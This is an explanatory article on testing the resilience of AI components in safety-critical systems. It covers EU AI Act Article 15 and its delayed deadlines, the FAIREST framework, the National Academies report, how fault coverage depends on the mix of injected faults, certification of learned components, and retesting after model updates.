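Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". They must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state their accuracy. The resilience requirement sets no pass mark for tests. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), identify shortcomings in the robustness provisions and hope that technical standards will address them. A checklist by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS,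 *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, suggests reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions as evidence of compliance. A fault-injection campaign could supply such reports.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

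Many factory systems will never come directly under Article 15. The amendment moved machinery into the same group of products as cars, to which most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether many systems count as high-risk. It excludes AI systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety. This would probably exclude the network that labels circuits in the small factory, but not one that stops a robot when a person comes near.

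### FAIREST and the National Academies report

None of these documents explains which disturbances to test first or how to plan for recovery. The FAIREST framework is meant to fill this gap for military systems. Emma Meno and colleagues at Virginia Tech developed it for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. SERC, a network of systems engineering researchers, published it on 17 December 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology*.

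FAIREST is about the time between a drop in an AI system's performance and a permanent repair. Peter Beling, who first led the project, listed some options for this period in a 2023 SERC presentation: adapt the model to the new conditions, retrain it on newly labelled data, or fall back on fixed rules.

In their framework, Meno and colleagues call disturbances "catalysts" and divide them into adversarial ones, such as deliberately poisoned data, and non-adversarial ones, such as data that gradually drift away from the training data. They also describe the attributes of catalysts. They intend this taxonomy for use in designing experiments, so a catalyst could be a factor in a factorial design, with its degrees of severity as the levels.

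FAIREST has nine elements in three phases: resilience planning, resilient response, and cooperation between people and AI. The elements are meant to help engineers write testable requirements. SERC's March 2026 summary names eight elements. The questions in the next table illustrate how the elements might apply to a stuck sensor in the small factory.

| Element | Possible question about the stuck sensor |
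|---|---|
| Degradation detection | How long does it take to notice that the labels have become worse? |
| Root cause attribution | Does the diagnosis point to the sensor or wrongly to the model? |
| Response | Does the node switch to a model that ignores this sensor? |
| Evaluation | Are the labels good enough after the switch? |
| Operator confidence | Does the operator trust the new labels too much or too little? |
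| Operator readiness | Does the operator know when to stop the line? |
| Execution assurance | Did the switch really happen on every node? |
| Retesting | Which tests must engineers repeat afterwards? |

The two elements about operators are a useful addition. Fault injection campaigns usually leave people out, even though overloaded operators delayed the cars during the San Francisco power failure.

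Meno and colleagues demonstrated FAIREST in a simulation in which several agents crossed a minefield in reduced visibility. A strategy based on the framework hit fewer mines than the degraded model did. This is an easy standard to meet, since almost any sensible response should do better than a model that keeps going despite the reduced visibility. The demonstration shows that a team can apply the method from start to finish, but not that FAIREST leads to better tests than another way of planning. The researchers also leave the choice of threshold values to future work, so a tester could complete all nine elements and still not know what number of mine hits should count as unacceptable.

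The National Academies report, published in October 2025, covers civilian systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Like FAIREST, the report assumes that learned components will sometimes fail and that the rest of the system must handle those failures. The National Academies also want better components that can report how uncertain they are, recognize inputs unlike their training data and let engineers trace an error to its cause.

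The report recommends dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors could cause severe harm. A separate team collects its own data and checks the results. This is more demanding than relying on a single average score, which can hide poor performance in rare situations.

Both approaches depend on a list of things that might go wrong. The National Academies warn that engineers can measure how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs only by using examples they already have, and that nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter. The same limit applies to FAIREST's catalysts.

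### Coverage depends on the mix of faults

Safety arguments often reduce a campaign to one percentage, coverage, which is the share of faults that the system handles. (Chip makers also speak of "fault coverage", but they mean the share of possible defects that a test detects, which measures the test and not the product.) When engineers inject two classes of fault, coverage is

C = w × c₁ + (1 − w) × c₂

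where c₁ and c₂ are the coverages of the two classes and w is the first class's share of the injected faults. In the next table, two invented systems face crashed nodes, which are easy to notice, and stuck sensors, which are not.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed nodes handled | 99% | 90% |
| Stuck sensors handled | 40% | 70% |
| Coverage with 900 crashes and 100 stuck sensors | 93.1% | 88.0% |
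| Coverage with 500 of each | 69.5% | 80.0% |
| Coverage with 100 crashes and 900 stuck sensors | 45.9% | 72.0% |

The maker of system X could raise the system's measured coverage from 69.5% to 93.1% without improving the product, by injecting a larger share of crashes. X ranks above system Y only if more than 77% of the injected faults are crashes. In a factory with 20 crashes and 80 stuck sensors a year, X would leave about 48 faults unhandled and Y about 26.

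Reporting c₁ and c₂ separately solves most of the problem, because readers can weight them by the mix of faults in their own factory. Diagnostic coverage, the ISO 26262 measure for hardware, similarly weights each type of failure by how often it occurs. Andreasyan and colleagues note that a product's compliance often depends on this measure.

Readers also need to know what the testers counted as handling a fault, since a robotaxi that loses its connection and stops on a motorway might have been recorded as a success.

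### Can fault tests certify a learned component?

Some engineers would use fault tests to certify only the protections around a learned component, such as monitors, backups and fallbacks. Others think the component itself can be certified, within stated limits.

One argument for certifying only the protections is that a learned component has no written specification. The National Academies observe that its training data is in effect its specification, and no dataset includes every possible input. Mathematical proofs of correct behaviour don't yet scale to large networks. By contrast, engineers can state exactly what a monitor should do when images are more than 200 milliseconds old, and test whether it does.

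Safety-critical systems also need to be far more reliable than a learned component is alone. The National Academies compare the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common target for such systems, one error in a billion. These figures measure different things, since a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive images and one wrong label needn't cause an accident. But even a classifier with 99.9% accuracy would make errors a million times as often as the target allows.

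Safeguards can close such a gap in principle. If a classifier is wrong 3% of the time and each of four safeguards independently misses 1% of its errors, the remaining error rate is 0.03 × 0.01⁴ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. The New Lines Institute is more pessimistic. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026), it argues that machine learning is difficult or impossible to use in safety-critical systems, which will sharply limit its benefits.

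The case for also certifying the component rests on the fact that certification does not guarantee perfection. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk while operating within a defined scope. A fixed model that meets a stated accuracy target in each scenario of a limited environment could satisfy that definition.

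Many protections also contain learned components. A monitor that decides whether it is too foggy to drive may rely on computer vision, which can make errors of its own. In the obstacle tests by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer that relied on the AI system's lane detection braked unnecessarily in fewer cases than the one that did not. Certifying the more useful layer therefore means vouching for the learned component it relies on.

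A fallback can also be dangerous if the perception behind it is wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then carried out a programmed pull-over manoeuvre while the pedestrian was still underneath. Surve and colleagues note that the car had lost track of where the pedestrian was. Testing the pull-over manoeuvre on its own might well have revealed no fault.

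Shared causes of failure also invalidate the calculation with four safeguards. If one in 1,000 classifier errors occurs in fog so thick that every safeguard fails too, the error rate can't fall below 0.03 × 0.001 = 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30,000 times the target.

Much of this dispute comes from treating a claim about fault tolerance as a claim about accuracy. Fault tests compare a system with its own reference runs. A network that labels the same 93% of circuits correctly with and without a flipped bit has tolerated the fault, but it still mislabels the other 7%. Fault tests can therefore support a claim that a learned component tolerates particular faults, much as they can for conventional software, but showing that the component is right often enough requires accuracy tests on representative data.

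For targets near one failure in a billion runs, the argument for relying on protections is stronger than the argument for relying on direct testing, which would require about three billion failure-free runs. But engineers have to test those protections together with the learned components they depend on, including under conditions that could disable several protections at once.

### Retesting after an update

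A test result applies to the version tested. Kapusta and colleagues want periodic checks, and additional ones after events such as an update. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly calls for ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model. For cars updated over the air, Andreasyan and colleagues list tasks that recur with each update, including repeating validation, checking for functions that have become worse, and producing new safety evidence.

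If an update changes only the model's weights, earlier tests of the network cables and the power supply still apply. Tests that involve the model usually don't, even if its average accuracy is unchanged, because a flipped bit or a stuck sensor may affect the updated model differently. A larger model may respond later or overheat the processor, so engineers need to repeat the timing tests as well.

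Comparing total failures can hide new weaknesses. Suppose the old model fails in 50 of 1,000 fault scenarios and the new one in 40. The update may have fixed 35 scenarios and broken 25 that used to work. If the update were equally likely to fix or break a scenario, a gap at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The 25 new failures are still real, and engineers should examine them before release. Engineers can identify these failures only by running both versions on the same scenarios, with the same fault times and random seeds.

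A full test campaign can take too long to repeat after every model update. Running the 1,458-scenario manufacturing experiment on a single computer would take about 30 days, so a factory that retrained its model every month would barely finish one campaign before the next update. Engineers could instead rerun every scenario that has caused a failure, every scenario with severe consequences and a random sample of the rest.

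According to Cooley, a high-risk system that is on the EU market before its new deadline generally becomes subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. Replacing a camera system's neural network with a different kind would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether retraining the same network on new data would.

When the same tests are reused, developers learn which scenarios matter and improve the model on those. The model's score can then rise while its performance under other faults stays the same or gets worse. The separate test team that the National Academies recommend could prevent this by adding, before each release, scenarios that the developers have not seen.
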